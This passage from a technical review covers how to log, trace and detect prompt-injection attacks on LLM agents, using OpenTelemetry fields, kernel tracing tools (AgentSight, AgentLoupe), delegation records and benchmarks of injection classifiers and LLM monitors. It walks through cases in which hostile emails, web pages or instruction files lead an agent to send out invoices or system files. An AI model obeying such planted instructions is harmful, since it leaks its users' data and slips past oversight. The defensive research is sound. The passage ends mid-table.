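The conventions give each kind of operation its own span. An agent's span covers the whole run and has child spans for each model call and tool execution. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists what each version added: details of tool calls in 1.38, the Model Context Protocol in 1.39, retrieval in 1.40 and multi-step workflows in 1.41. An application built with an older library may therefore emit valid records that contain no retrieval spans.

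Each field has a requirement level. For a model call, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* sets them as follows:

- **Required:** the type of operation and the provider's name, and nothing else.
- **Conditionally required:** fields such as the conversation ID, the requested model and the type of any error, when they are available or applicable.
- **Recommended:** the model that actually answered, token counts, settings such as temperature, and the reason the model stopped.
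- **Opt-in:** the input messages, the output messages, the system instructions and the definitions of the tools.

Agent spans follow the same pattern. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* calls for recording the agent's name, ID and version where the application has them, and the ID of any data source the agent uses. Recording the system instructions and messages is opt-in.

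The arguments and results of tool calls also have standard fields. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* explains that observability tools don't capture prompt content or tool arguments by default, because both can contain sensitive data. By default, they record metadata such as model names, token counts and durations.

So a default trace of the invoice theft would show three tool calls, which read mail, searched files and sent mail, with a model call before and after each. This is more useful than the web log because it shows that the assistant read mail and then sent an email while handling a single request. But an employee who asked the assistant to find an invoice and send it to a client would produce much the same sequence. The trace omits the prompt, the supplier's email and the recipient's address, which would distinguish the two cases.

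The next table compares the evidence for the four threats with the standard fields. "None" means that the field list in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* has no matching field. The project has since moved the list to a new repository, where it may have added more fields.

| Threat | Evidence needed | Standard field | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Text the model read, in order | `gen_ai.input.messages` | Off |
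| | IDs of retrieved documents | `gen_ai.retrieval.documents` | Depends on the library |
| | Source and hash of each document | None | Absent |
| | Tool descriptions | `gen_ai.tool.definitions` | Off |
| Manipulation over several turns | Link between turns | `gen_ai.conversation.id` | On where the library has the ID |
| | Safety score for each turn | `gen_ai.evaluation.score.value` | Absent unless a separate evaluator runs |
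| Misused tools | Name of the tool | `gen_ai.tool.name` | On |
| | Arguments | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | Off |
| | User's identity and approval | None | Absent |
| Leaks between sessions | Owner of a cached item and its recipient | None | Absent |

Switching on content recording fills the "off" rows but not the "absent" ones. For example, a standard record of a retrieved document needs to contain only an ID and a relevance score, so the deployer has to add the source and the hash as custom fields. Libraries do have to list messages in the order they sent them to the model, so an investigator can recover the rough position of any message. But a library may truncate the messages, and if it cuts from the end, it could remove the newest email.

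OpenTelemetry recommends against recording tool descriptions by default because they can be large. If an attacker poisons a description, as in the attacks tested in *When the Manual Lies*, the default record would omit the harmful text. Recording a hash of each description would take almost no space and would at least show that one had changed.

Some of the gaps are deliberate. Kovrr's *OpenTelemetry and AI Governance* (2026) argues that the conventions describe what happened but not whether it was acceptable, because a standard verdict would need a standard policy and every organisation's policy is different. It says the records also lack the authority of the person the agent acted for and the sensitivity of the data. Kovrr sells software that supplies this missing information, so it has an interest in reporting the gap, but the field list confirms that the gap exists.

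Sampling can still discard these records. Busy systems often keep only a fraction of their traces, and some decide which to keep when a span begins. OpenTelemetry lists the operation, provider, model, and server address and port as fields that can matter for that decision. None of them would distinguish the invoice theft from an ordinary summary. If the company keeps one trace in ten at random, it has a 90 per cent chance of losing the one it needs. It would do better to decide after the trace is complete, and to keep every trace in which the assistant sent a file.

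### Whether the conventions became stable in June 2026

Sources disagree on whether these fields are stable. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* lists their status as "Development", with an updated transition plan due before the conventions become stable. The notice that replaced that page, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, reports a new repository but no change of status. Shah (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions*, reports that the project released a stable version in June 2026, but neither page supports this.

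When Wang checked that repository on August 21 (*OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, 2026), it still marked the conventions as in development and had no official release. The June event was therefore a move, which Shah may have mistaken for a release. His sample code also uses two fields that OpenTelemetry lists as deprecated, `gen_ai.system` and `gen_ai.prompt`.

Version 1.37 of OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, but OpenTelemetry tells the makers of existing libraries to keep emitting the old version unless the deployer sets a particular environment variable. Two applications in the same company can therefore follow the conventions but use different names for the same information. A detection rule that searches only for the new name would find nothing in the older application's records, and the empty result could be mistaken for an absence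 of attacks.

Kovrr suggests translating incoming fields into the company's own names, so that when the standard changes, the company updates one translation table instead of every rule. Wang advises staying on a fixed version of the standard and testing the fields that actually arrive. A security team probably needs to do both.

### What current tools send

Widely used coding assistants already support OpenTelemetry to different extents. According to OpenTelemetry, Microsoft's Copilot in the VS Code editor emits traces, metrics and events. OpenAI's Codex exports log events and metrics for API requests, tool calls and sessions. Anthropic's Claude Code exports metrics and log events, and its support for traces is in beta at the time of writing.

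Copilot's telemetry setting by itself records only names, counts and timings. A second setting adds the full prompts, system instructions, tool descriptions, and the arguments and results of tool calls to the spans. An administrator who has turned on telemetry and sees traces arriving could easily believe that this content is being recorded too.

Tracing platforms such as LangSmith, Langfuse and Phoenix collect traces and display them in readable form, but they can only display what an application sends. OpenTelemetry demonstrates a similar viewer, the free Aspire Dashboard, which shows prompts, responses and tool calls as a conversation. It would show timings but not the conversation if it were connected to a default installation.

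Content can also be lost when traces are exported. Wang, writing for the gateway company TrueFoundry, describes an option that removes inputs and outputs from the traces its gateway exports but keeps token counts, timings and model names. A security team relying on the exported copy would lack text that may still exist in the gateway. Wang also notes that a gateway captures only the traffic that passes through it. Retrieval from a local store, or a tool running inside the application, needs its own instrumentation. For a related reason, Uber's engineers collected records on each laptop instead.

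Leaving content off protects privacy, since stored prompts can include sensitive details such as salaries and passwords. For companies that do want to keep content, OpenTelemetry's conventions include an optional event that carries the messages separately from the main trace. A company could send these events to a restricted store, open only to investigators, while its engineers work with the ordinary traces. However, *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* warns that events aren't yet available in some programming languages.

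A documented setting also does not guarantee that the records reach storage, so the deployer should check with a harmless test. The deployer could put a distinctive phrase in a prompt, another in a retrieved document and a third in a tool result, then search the stored records for all three.

### Sightline and the choice of where to record

A large application may call models from dozens of places in its code. Static analysis, which examines source code without running it, seems well suited to finding them. It could list every model call, then trace which data enters each prompt and where the output goes. A call that takes in outside email and can lead to an outgoing message would be an obvious place to record everything. Researchers have built analyses that trace data into and out of LLM calls, mainly to find vulnerabilities.

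*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines a completed LLM call to work out which inputs the output used and which were merely present. It needs the full prompt and the full response, so it can't tell a company where to begin recording.

It addresses the problem that no program code describes what happens inside a model. An analysis that follows data through an application therefore has to make the safe but overly broad assumption that every input affects every output, as FIDES does with its labels.

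Sightline works in three steps:

1. **Measure the reading.** Programs usually build prompts from templates with placeholders, such as a slot for a retrieved document. A transformer, the design behind most LLMs, moves information between positions in the text through attention, a set of weights that determine how much each position draws on earlier ones. Most models have hundreds of separate attention heads, each with its own weights. If a placeholder fills the positions *S*, and *a*ₜᵢ is the weight that output position *t* gives to earlier position *i*, one head's reading of the placeholder is the sum of *a*ₜᵢ over all *i* in *S*.
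2. **Separate reading from use.** A model can read something heavily and ignore it. Sightline therefore trains a simple classifier on labelled examples to recognise which patterns of reading, across all the heads, go with actual use.
3. **Set a threshold with a known error rate.** It takes one input that truly affected the output from each of *n* groups of related programs, sorts their scores, and uses the *k*-th lowest as the cut-off, where *k* is α(*n* + 1) rounded down and α is the share of true connections the user is willing to miss.

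In the last step, with α at 1 per cent, *k* is 10 for 1,000 groups, but it rounds down to zero for fewer than 99, which leaves no cut-off to use. Few companies have 99 separate groups of programs with labelled calls, so most would have to use a threshold from public code and assume that their applications resemble it.

Xu and colleagues proved that, in a standard transformer, small changes to an input can affect the output only through attention. They also proved that a weak reading doesn't show that the input had no effect, so the method relies on a measured error rate.

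In tests on code from 2,103 families of open-source projects, Sightline missed about 1 per cent of true connections. It removed 44 to 66 per cent of the false ones, depending on the model, compared with 22 to 38 per cent for the best competing method. Sightline took 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call, which is fast enough to run on every recorded call of a modest application.

They also tested it on an agent under attack by replaying recorded AgentDojo tasks. It removed half of the unnecessary labels, and a policy in the style of FIDES still blocked all 34 attack calls. That is encouraging for a design whose main drawback was blocking useful work. But the sample is small, and even if the calls were independent, no misses in 34 would be compatible with a true miss rate of about 8 per cent.

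The results have other limits. The four models were small, with at most about 8 billion parameters. An LLM filled in plausible values for the placeholders because the real ones weren't available, and three other LLMs supplied the reference labels. Sightline can handle a closed model by running the same prompt and response through an open one, and this worked about as well as using the original model's internals. However, the "closed" models in that test were the same four small ones with their internals set aside, so it is still unknown whether a small open model can stand in for a current commercial one.

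In the study, between 86 and 88 per cent of the placeholders in the new test data affected the output, so a company would save little by guessing which inputs it could safely leave out of its records.

Sightline also needs a record of which part of the prompt came from which placeholder. OpenTelemetry's message format keeps the order and role of each message, but if a program pastes a retrieved document into the middle of the user's message, the stored record doesn't show where the document begins. The boundaries between the five emails in the office assistant's trace could be lost in the same way, since the emails arrive as one tool result. The application has this information when it fills in the template, but a gateway further along receives only the finished text. The best place to record the boundaries is therefore the code that builds the prompt, which can log the template's version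 and the start, end and source of each inserted piece.

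## Linking model activity to system actions and to the authority behind them

Suppose the company gives the office assistant a fourth tool, which runs short scripts to turn suppliers' attachments into spreadsheets. The application can record the script the model wrote and its result. But if the script starts a second program, and that program opens other files or contacts an outside server, the application's trace may contain no record of those actions.

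The operating system can supply the missing part. Every program has to ask its kernel, or core, to start a process, open a file or make a network connection. Security tools such as Falco and Tracee log these requests, which are called system calls. Their logs would show that a script ran, opened a folder and connected to an address, but not the employee's prompt or the supplier's email.

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that is asked to tidy up some code but reads a malicious web page and adds a backdoor instead. The application trace contains a successful call to run a script, and the system log contains a shell process writing to a file. An ordinary edit could leave the same two entries. An investigator with both logs still has to work out which entries belong together, and a busy machine may produce thousands.

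### AgentSight

AgentSight joins the two kinds of record from outside the application, so developers don't have to change the agent's code. It relies on eBPF, a feature of the Linux kernel that lets an administrator attach small programs to chosen events. The kernel checks each program first to make sure that it will finish and won't corrupt memory. AgentSight works in five steps:

1. It captures the model traffic. Applications encrypt their model API calls with TLS, the usual protocol for secure web connections, so a recorder on the network would get unreadable data. AgentSight attaches to the encryption library's send and receive functions instead, where the text is still in the clear.
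2. A second group of probes captures new processes, opened files and network connections.
3. A filter in the kernel builds a family tree of the agent's processes and discards events from any process outside it.
4. A program outside the kernel matches the remaining events to model responses.
5. A second LLM reads the combined record and judges whether the agent's actions fit its task.

The fourth step is the difficult one. The family tree shows that a program descends from the agent, but the agent may have made dozens of model calls, and the tree doesn't show which response led to the program. AgentSight therefore also checks whether the action came within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a response, and whether a file name, web address or command in the response reappears in the system call. Zheng and colleagues say that the three signals together "definitively establish" cause,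 which seems too strong. Two responses can mention the same file, and an unrelated action can fall within the window.

In AgentSight's security test, an agent had to download and build a C program. The project's instructions pointed to a web page containing a hidden prompt, which led the agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events, from the first page request to the outgoing connection, and merged them into 37. The second LLM reported an attack with high confidence because the actions didn't fit the stated task. However, the test covered only one attack, and the paper doesn't report how often the same LLM would raise an alarm over a harmless build. That LLM also reads text that the attacker wrote, so it could be open to the manipulation that Xiang and colleagues warn about in LLM judges.

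The other two case studies concern faults. In one, an agent kept calling a search tool with the same wrong arguments. In the other, six coding agents working on one project delayed each other by locking files. AgentSight could show these delays because it recorded all the agents' processes together.

### AgentLoupe and delayed actions

The family tree doesn't help when a program outside it carries out the action. Suppose the supplier's email leads the office assistant to save a script and schedule it to run overnight. The operating system's scheduler later runs the script, which copies new invoices to an outside server. AgentSight would discard these events because the scheduler doesn't descend from the assistant. Even if it kept them, they would occur hours after the assistant scheduled the script, far longer than half a second.

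Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, address this by labelling whatever the agent touches. AgentLoupe captures model traffic and system calls much as AgentSight does. It recognises prompts and responses by looking for markers that appear near the start of OpenAI and Anthropic messages, and then does the following:

1. The kernel gives each new, independent prompt a number, the chain ID, and attaches it to the thread (a single line of execution within a program) that sent the prompt.
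2. Any process that the thread starts inherits the number.
3. When a labelled process writes a file, the kernel stores the number against that file.
4. A process that later opens or runs the file takes on the number. Network connections can pass it on too.

In the example, the saved script carries the chain ID of the morning's prompt. The scheduler reads the ID when it opens the file, and the two o'clock connection also carries it. An investigator can search for that ID to find the model call that produced the script, without comparing times or wording.

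These labels tend to spread. If the scheduler kept the number indefinitely, every later job might look like the assistant's work. AgentLoupe therefore starts a new chain for each independent prompt and records a link to the old one. It also blocks older labels from replacing newer ones and labels from crossing between sessions, but logs the blocked transfers so that an analyst can still follow the connection. Administrators can also make labels expire, which reduces clutter, but a job that waits longer than the expiry time would lose its link to the prompt.

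Bao and colleagues tested AgentLoupe on two cases. In the first, a scheduled script like the one above opened a remote-control connection. AgentLoupe collected 165 log entries covering five model calls, and these recorded the whole path from the user's request to the connection. In the second, an agent wrote a bad instruction into a file of standing instructions that coding agents read when they start. A later session read the file and ran a harmless test command in response to an ordinary request. The 126 log entries from this case linked the two sessions through the file.

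The second case resembles a false note planted in the office assistant's memory on Monday and used on Friday. AgentLoupe could link the two events if the assistant keeps its memory in a local file. But many applications keep it in a database on another server, and the label would probably be lost when the note is stored there and read back.

AgentLoupe's advantage over AgentSight on these cases is inferred from AgentSight's design. The inference is convincing, but the paper lists a direct comparison on such cases as future work. The experimenters also did not measure how often labels reach files they shouldn't, or fail to reach files they should. They did measure running time for both tools, using Claude Code. The table shows their results beside those from the original AgentSight paper. Each figure is the increase over running the task with no recording.

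| Task | AgentSight, 2025 test | AgentSight, 2026 test | AgentLoupe, 2026 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling code | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

The two tests used different machines, models and tasks, with three runs per task in 2025 and five in 2026. An agent's running time also varies from run to run, so differences of a percentage point or two mean little. With AgentLoupe running but labelling switched off, the code compiled 0.1 per cent faster than with no recording, which can only be noise. Labelling accounted for nearly all of the 7.7 per cent slowdown in compilation, which makes a great many system calls. None of these figures includes the overhead of running a second LLM over the records.

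Few companies would object to an office assistant that runs 8 per cent slower. A bigger drawback is that AgentLoupe keeps its labels in the kernel's working memory, so restarting the machine would presumably erase them unless something saved and restored them. The log entries would remain, and an investigator could still search them by hand for the script's name.

### Records of who permitted an action

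A complete record of an action may still not show whether anyone allowed it. Suppose the accounts department has two standing arrangements with the office assistant. It summarises each employee's supplier mail every morning, and it sends approved invoices to an outside auditor. An invoice then goes to an address the investigator doesn't recognise. If the assistant sent it under the auditor arrangement, the auditor may simply have a new address, but if it was sent under the mail-summary arrangement, it was almost certainly stolen. The record would show the same employee, assistant and tools in either case.

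*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) defines a delegation as a lasting grant of authority from a person or service to an agent. The paper proves that ordinary logs are not, in general, enough to determine which delegation an action came under. Suppose the logged events came under two delegations. The log contains the details of each event and the causal links between events, but none of this depends on which delegation each event belongs to, so the log would be the same however the events were divided. With six events, the log is consistent with all 2⁶ − 2 = 62 ways of dividing them so that each delegation has at least one.

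The proof depends on the assumption that no detail in the log reveals the delegation. If the company gave the auditor job its own login, the log would contain such a detail and the proof would not apply. Separate logins become harder to manage when agents create helper agents and pass work to them.

A trace ID is a poor substitute for a delegation ID because an ordinary trace groups events by cause, not by the delegation that authorized them. The mail-summary delegation covers every morning of the year, so it includes hundreds of traces, and retries and helper agents may start more. A single trace can also contain actions under two delegations, for example if a mail summary triggers the auditor job.

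Mishra and Sharad therefore keep two separate graphs. The execution graph links events by cause, as tracing does. The authority graph links a delegation to any further delegations made under it, such as when an agent hands part of its job to a helper. An investigator can then retrieve everything that happened under one delegation, including the helpers' actions, even if it spans many traces.

A gateway between the agent and its tools collects the information. It verifies the user's identity, issues or checks the delegation ID and attaches it to each tool call. It also translates each tool's own operation names into common verbs such as read, write, share and invoke. Each record must have seven fields:

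- the time
- an event ID
- the delegation ID
- the user
- the agent
- the tool
- the verb

Optional fields include the parent delegation, the file's sensitivity and whether data left the company. The gateway doesn't need to store prompts or file contents.

According to the paper, adding only a delegation ID to a company's existing OpenTelemetry traces, which can carry extra fields, would leave too much undefined. Someone would still have to decide who may issue IDs and how a helper's ID relates to its parent's. A missing ID could mean that nobody delegated the action or that the logging failed. In the proposed design, only the gateway's own IDs count as evidence, and the gateway explicitly marks any event that arrives without one.

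The seven fields identify a delegation but do not show what it allowed. For the office assistant, the company should store the wording and limits of each delegation when it issues the ID. An investigator who finds an outgoing invoice under delegation 52 needs to know that the delegated task was "summarise my supplier mail".

The evaluation is mostly a simulation, with 10,000 users and 100,000 agents. It covers three kinds of work: reading from several tools in parallel, sharing a task among agents, and retrying failed steps. In the parallel work, the median delegation was split into 35 causally separate pieces, and grouping events by trace recovered a median of only 6 per cent of a delegation's events. In the retry work, the figures were 55 pieces and 4 per cent. In the shared tasks, each delegation happened to form one connected trace, so grouping by trace recovered all of a delegation's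 events in the median case.

Two other methods, which also group events that are close together in time, recovered all the events in the median case. But the measure doesn't penalise a method for including events from other delegations, and the paper's text and results table disagree about some of these methods' scores. The gateway's records necessarily scored perfectly, because the gateway also supplied the correct answers. That score covers only the tool calls that went through the gateway, which made up 80 per cent of tool calls in the simulation. So the experiment is mainly evidence of how poorly trace IDs can perform when work is fragmented.

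A smaller test with real tool calls produced about 70,000 events. The average record grew from 341 to 588 bytes, and the added delay was below 0.3 milliseconds for 95 per cent of calls. Mishra and Sharad expect both record size and delay to increase in a large deployment.

### Applying the three kinds of record to the office assistant

In the scheduled script case, the employee asks for a mail summary on Tuesday, and the script copies the invoices early on Wednesday. The next table applies if the company has turned on content recording and the script tool runs on the company's own server.

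| Record | What it would show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Application trace | The supplier's email in the context, and the script in the arguments of the tool call | Everything the script did on Wednesday |
| AgentSight | Tuesday's model traffic, and the files and processes that the tool created | Wednesday's run, because the scheduler started it |
| AgentLoupe | Wednesday's run, the invoices it opened and the address it contacted, all with Tuesday's chain ID | What the outside server did with the invoices, and whose authority the assistant was using |
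| Gateway's delegation record | The script tool running for employee 4471 under her mail-summary delegation | Wednesday's run, because the script didn't go through the gateway |

An investigator would probably start with Wednesday's connection and follow its chain ID back to Tuesday's model call. The application trace would supply the email, and the gateway would supply the delegation. However, the three systems use different identifiers for the same work, so the company has to connect them. It could use the ID that a model provider includes in each response, which appears in the decrypted traffic and has a standard field in OpenTelemetry. The gateway can record the trace ID to connect its events to the application's.

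Together, the records would establish that the script came from a model call whose context contained the supplier's email, and that the employee had asked only for a summary. They would not prove that the email caused the model to write the script, because a chain ID links a prompt to the calls that followed from it but does not identify which passage in the context led to the script.

Tracing the original invoice theft requires a different mix of records. The assistant used its ordinary mail tool. If the company rents its mail service from a provider, as many do, kernel records on its server would show the same connection to that provider as for any legitimate email. The gateway's record would be more useful because it could show that the assistant shared data with an outside recipient under the mail-summary delegation. It would attribute the email to the employee's delegation even though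 she never intended it, because Mishra and Sharad's model records only which authority the agent used. They leave intent to other methods.

None of these methods can track the email after it reaches the provider. If the assistant had instead created a forwarding rule in the employee's mailbox, the gateway might log one write to the mail settings. The provider's servers would then forward each new message without another tool call, and only the provider's audit log would record this forwarding. When an assistant runs entirely in a provider's cloud, as in ShadowLeak, the customer has even less evidence, because they have no kernel to attach probes to and may not be able to put a gateway in front of the tools.

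AgentLoupe has a similar limit within a company, because it keeps its labels in one machine's kernel and its design includes no way to pass them to another machine. A company with ten servers would need to install it on all ten and match up the connections between the servers.

### The AI tool in the Binance theft

The question of whose authority an AI tool uses became a practical one in October 2026, when attackers stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's incident report. On October 20, the attackers used an engineer's compromised computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of systems belonging to two wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs wallet transactions.

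The published accounts cover employees' permissions in more detail than the tool's. *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (EconoTimes) quotes the company's co-chief executive as saying that Binance had loosened some permissions during the year's AI push and would now limit staff to the information their jobs require. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal lists an "over-broad deployment permission" among the conventional steps of the attack, separately from the AI tool. Neither article shows that the tool itself had too much access. Cabral (2026), in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist*, reports that Binance rebuilt systems and withdrew credentials connected with the affected engineers.

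These accounts leave open what the tool could reach, whose identity it used and what it logged. If it ran with powerful credentials of its own, the attackers may have gained access that the engineer never had, which would make the tool a confused deputy. If it had only the engineer's rights, it may have done little more than save the attackers time. A record of the user and the credential behind each tool call would help distinguish these possibilities.

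Such a record would still name the engineer as the user, because the requests came from his computer and a gateway can verify only the account. Kernel records from that computer might show whether the requests came from the engineer's usual program or from the malware, if someone had installed the probes beforehand and the attackers hadn't disabled them.

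## Detecting attacks in the records

The invoice theft may leave a complete trace, but a detector has to find it among thousands of traces from ordinary mail summaries. A company can use fixed rules, statistical baselines, trained classifiers or a second LLM that reads the trace, listed here roughly from cheapest to most expensive. A large system will probably need more than one.

### Fixed rules and schema checks

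A fixed rule checks recorded values against a condition written in advance, such as the rule about attachments to new addresses. If that rule applied only when the same request had also read outside mail, it would no longer flag many ordinary messages to new clients but would still catch the invoice theft. It would also flag an employee's request to forward a supplier's contract to a new lawyer.

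A schema check tests whether data has the expected form, such as a date in a date field. Zhang and colleagues add checks that need only counting, such as counting the invisible characters in a prompt or limiting the tokens a request uses, for example to 100,000. Ordinary code runs these checks in a tiny fraction of the time a model call takes, so the application can run them on everything.

Detectors that match keywords and text patterns do much worse. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested one that caught 3.5 per cent of the injections in their main test set, with no false alarms there. It also flagged 23 per cent of a separate set of harmless texts that resemble attacks.

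### Statistical baselines

A statistical baseline describes normal activity from past records, and the detector flags departures from it. Zhang and colleagues suggest tracking the number of tool calls per prompt and the cost of serving each user. If a mail summary normally takes one to four tool calls, a request that takes 60 is probably stuck in a loop or part of a denial-of-service attack. The invoice theft took three calls, so this baseline would miss it. A baseline of the tool calls' arguments would be more likely to catch it if the assistant had never written to that address before.

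Baselines are built from past activity, so almost everything looks unusual in a new deployment, and routine quarter-end invoicing can look like an attack every quarter. Comparing activity with a baseline is quick, but a measure such as daily cost per user can trigger an alarm only after the costs have built up.

*TraceAegis* (2025) builds a more elaborate baseline by learning normal sequences of steps from an agent's past traces. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) notes that TraceAegis scored above 0.94 on F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alerts that are real, but needs labelled templates for each scenario. It therefore suits an assistant with a few fixed jobs better than one that takes any request.

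*From Noise to Signal* (2026) compares rule-based, statistical and LLM detection on 75 scenarios from ordinary endpoint logs, 51 of them anomalous. The rule-based tool caught 16 of the anomalies and the statistical one caught 13, with one false alarm between them. The best of three LLMs caught 45, with two false alarms among the 24 normal scenarios. The logs weren't traces from LLM applications, and the sample is too small to establish a false-alarm rate, but it is plausible that rule-based and statistical tools raise few false alarms and miss many anomalies.

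### Trained classifiers

A classifier is a model, usually a small one, that learns from labelled examples to score each text or trace. The operator sets a threshold, and any score above it triggers an alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen prompt-injection classifiers on three benchmarks. AgentDojo and τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline, supplied the kind of tool output that an agent's detector has to screen. BIPIA plants instructions in emails, tables and answers about code. The table's middle columns show the share of injections that five of the classifiers caught when Liu set each threshold to give 1 per cent false alarms. The last column uses the default thresholds.

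| Classifier | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA | Harmless AgentDojo tasks with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 17.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 2.1% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 59.8% |

PIGuard was the best of all fifteen on BIPIA and close to the worst on AgentDojo because its published training data includes 1,116 BIPIA inputs. The data also contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short standalone prompts. PIGuard detected 52.1 per cent of the outputs carrying those instructions and 55.8 per cent of the outputs carrying the nine that were not in the data, so training on the attack text didn't help when the surrounding text was unfamiliar. Horizon-Labs's training data included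 structured tool outputs with planted instructions, and Liu found none of the benchmarks' attacks in the parts that contained injections.

False-alarm rates carried over between the two agent benchmarks much better than detection rates did. A company can also measure false alarms on its own assistant's traffic without having any attacks to test with. In one false alarm, PIGuard gave its maximum score to a tool result containing only a notice that a password had been updated.

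Classifiers that read whole traces have the same weakness. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) trained five kinds of classifier on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic agent traces, and tested them on AgentDojo. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless trace, so guessing gives 0.5. The five classifiers scored between 0.47 and 0.52. When trained on AgentDojo itself, the same designs scored between 0.74 and 0.996. The top score is probably weak evidence that the classifier can detect hijacking, because five fixed attack phrases appeared in 99.6 per cent of the compromised AgentDojo traces and in no harmless one.

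On AgentDrift, a detector that used tool names lost its advantage over one that ignored them once about half the tool calls used tools missing from its training data. Hiding some tool names at random during training largely prevented this loss. A company that adds a calendar tool to its assistant should still recheck the detector's threshold, because the threshold failed for reasons not limited to new tools.

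The classifiers in Liu's test have between 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Models of that size normally respond much faster than the assistant's own LLM, so the application can screen each tool output before passing it to the LLM.

### A second LLM that reads the trace

A second LLM can compare the user's request with what the agent did. In the invoice theft, the employee asked for a summary, but the assistant sent a file to an outside address. A capable model should recognise this mismatch even if it hasn't seen a similar attack.

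Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, a prompt Meta released for this purpose. The prompt gives the second LLM the request and the tool calls but not the tool results, so that LLM never sees the attacker's email directly.

| Model running AlignmentCheck | Test traces | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% |
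| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDrift | 84.7% | 22.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% |

Detection held up on both benchmarks, although Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo, which may inflate the AgentDojo results. With Claude, however, false alarms were eight times as common on AgentDrift as on AgentDojo. AgentDrift's test traces include harmless ones that are deliberately hard to tell from attacks.

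Uber's detector gives its second LLM more evidence, including the source code of the tools. On Uber's own benchmark, it caught 28 of 42 attacks and flagged none of the 260 harmless tasks. Li and colleagues ran Meta's LlamaFirewall on the same tasks, where it caught eight attacks and raised 40 false alarms. On AgentDojo, LlamaFirewall caught 37 of 38 attacks. The comparison calls for some caution because Li and colleagues built both the benchmark and Uber's detector, but that alone is unlikely to explain why LlamaFirewall's detection rate was 97 per cent on AgentDojo and 19 per cent on Uber's benchmark.

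A check on actions misses attacks that only change the answer. If the supplier's email made the assistant report the wrong delivery date, no tool call would look out of place. One of two LLM judges that Liu tested caught about 1 per cent of the BIPIA attacks that altered how the model answered the user's own question. Liu had asked that judge only about unrequested actions. A broader question might catch more attacks but also raise more false alarms.

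This is also the slowest method. A full investigation by Uber's detector took an average of 29.7 seconds per task, which is acceptable for reviewing the previous day's traces but too slow to run before every tool call.

### Harmless text that resembles an attack

A detector that relies only on wording will raise some false alarms, because genuine suppliers send instructions too. In practice, classifiers also flag harmless text about the same subjects as attacks.

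Shire and Kim collected 872 harmless texts about security, prompts or instructions from public datasets and wrote another 600. Their best classifier had an F1 score above 0.98 in the main test but flagged 31 per cent of the public texts. Raising the threshold would not have helped much, because in one training run about a third of all the harmless texts scored 0.9 or higher. Adding similar harmless examples to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on the texts Shire and Kim had written, but most of the false alarms on the public texts remained. These rates apply to a deliberately difficult set of texts, which an IT help desk would see every day but a warehouse might rarely see.

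Checking the assistant's action against the user's request avoids some of this, since it doesn't matter how suspicious an email sounds if the assistant only summarises it. The difficulty is then deciding what the user authorised. "Deal with this morning's supplier mail" might or might not cover sending an invoice. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an LLM classifier that approves or blocks a coding agent's actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented to it.

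### Attacks spread over several turns

A detector that scores each turn separately can miss a conversation that becomes harmful gradually. For example, if the alarm threshold is 0.8, five turns with risk scores of 0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 raise no alarm. One remedy, common in industrial quality control, is to keep a running total of how far each score is above or below a normal level, resetting the total to zero whenever it would become negative. With a normal level of 0.3, the totals are 0, 0.05, 0.25, 0.55 and 0.95, so the fifth turn raises an alarm.

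The same sum would flag a novelist who spends an afternoon writing a heist scene. It works only within a linked conversation, so detecting an attack through the assistant's memory requires the trace IDs that connect the note saved on Monday to the theft on Friday.

Some attacks pass through several systems. Li and colleagues re-created one in which an email automatically opened a ticket containing hidden instructions, and a coding agent later read the ticket and sent out credentials. Uber's detector flagged the injection, the access to the credentials and the outgoing transfer, but this was a single staged attack. Shire and Kim tested only single messages, and the per-turn safety scores that Zhang and colleagues propose have no published test. There is therefore little evidence on how well any detector handles slow attacks.

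### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a service handles a million requests a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector catches 95 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless requests. A second check keeps 90 per cent of the real alerts and 2 per cent of the false ones.

| Stage | Malicious | Harmless | Total | Share malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 | 0.01% |
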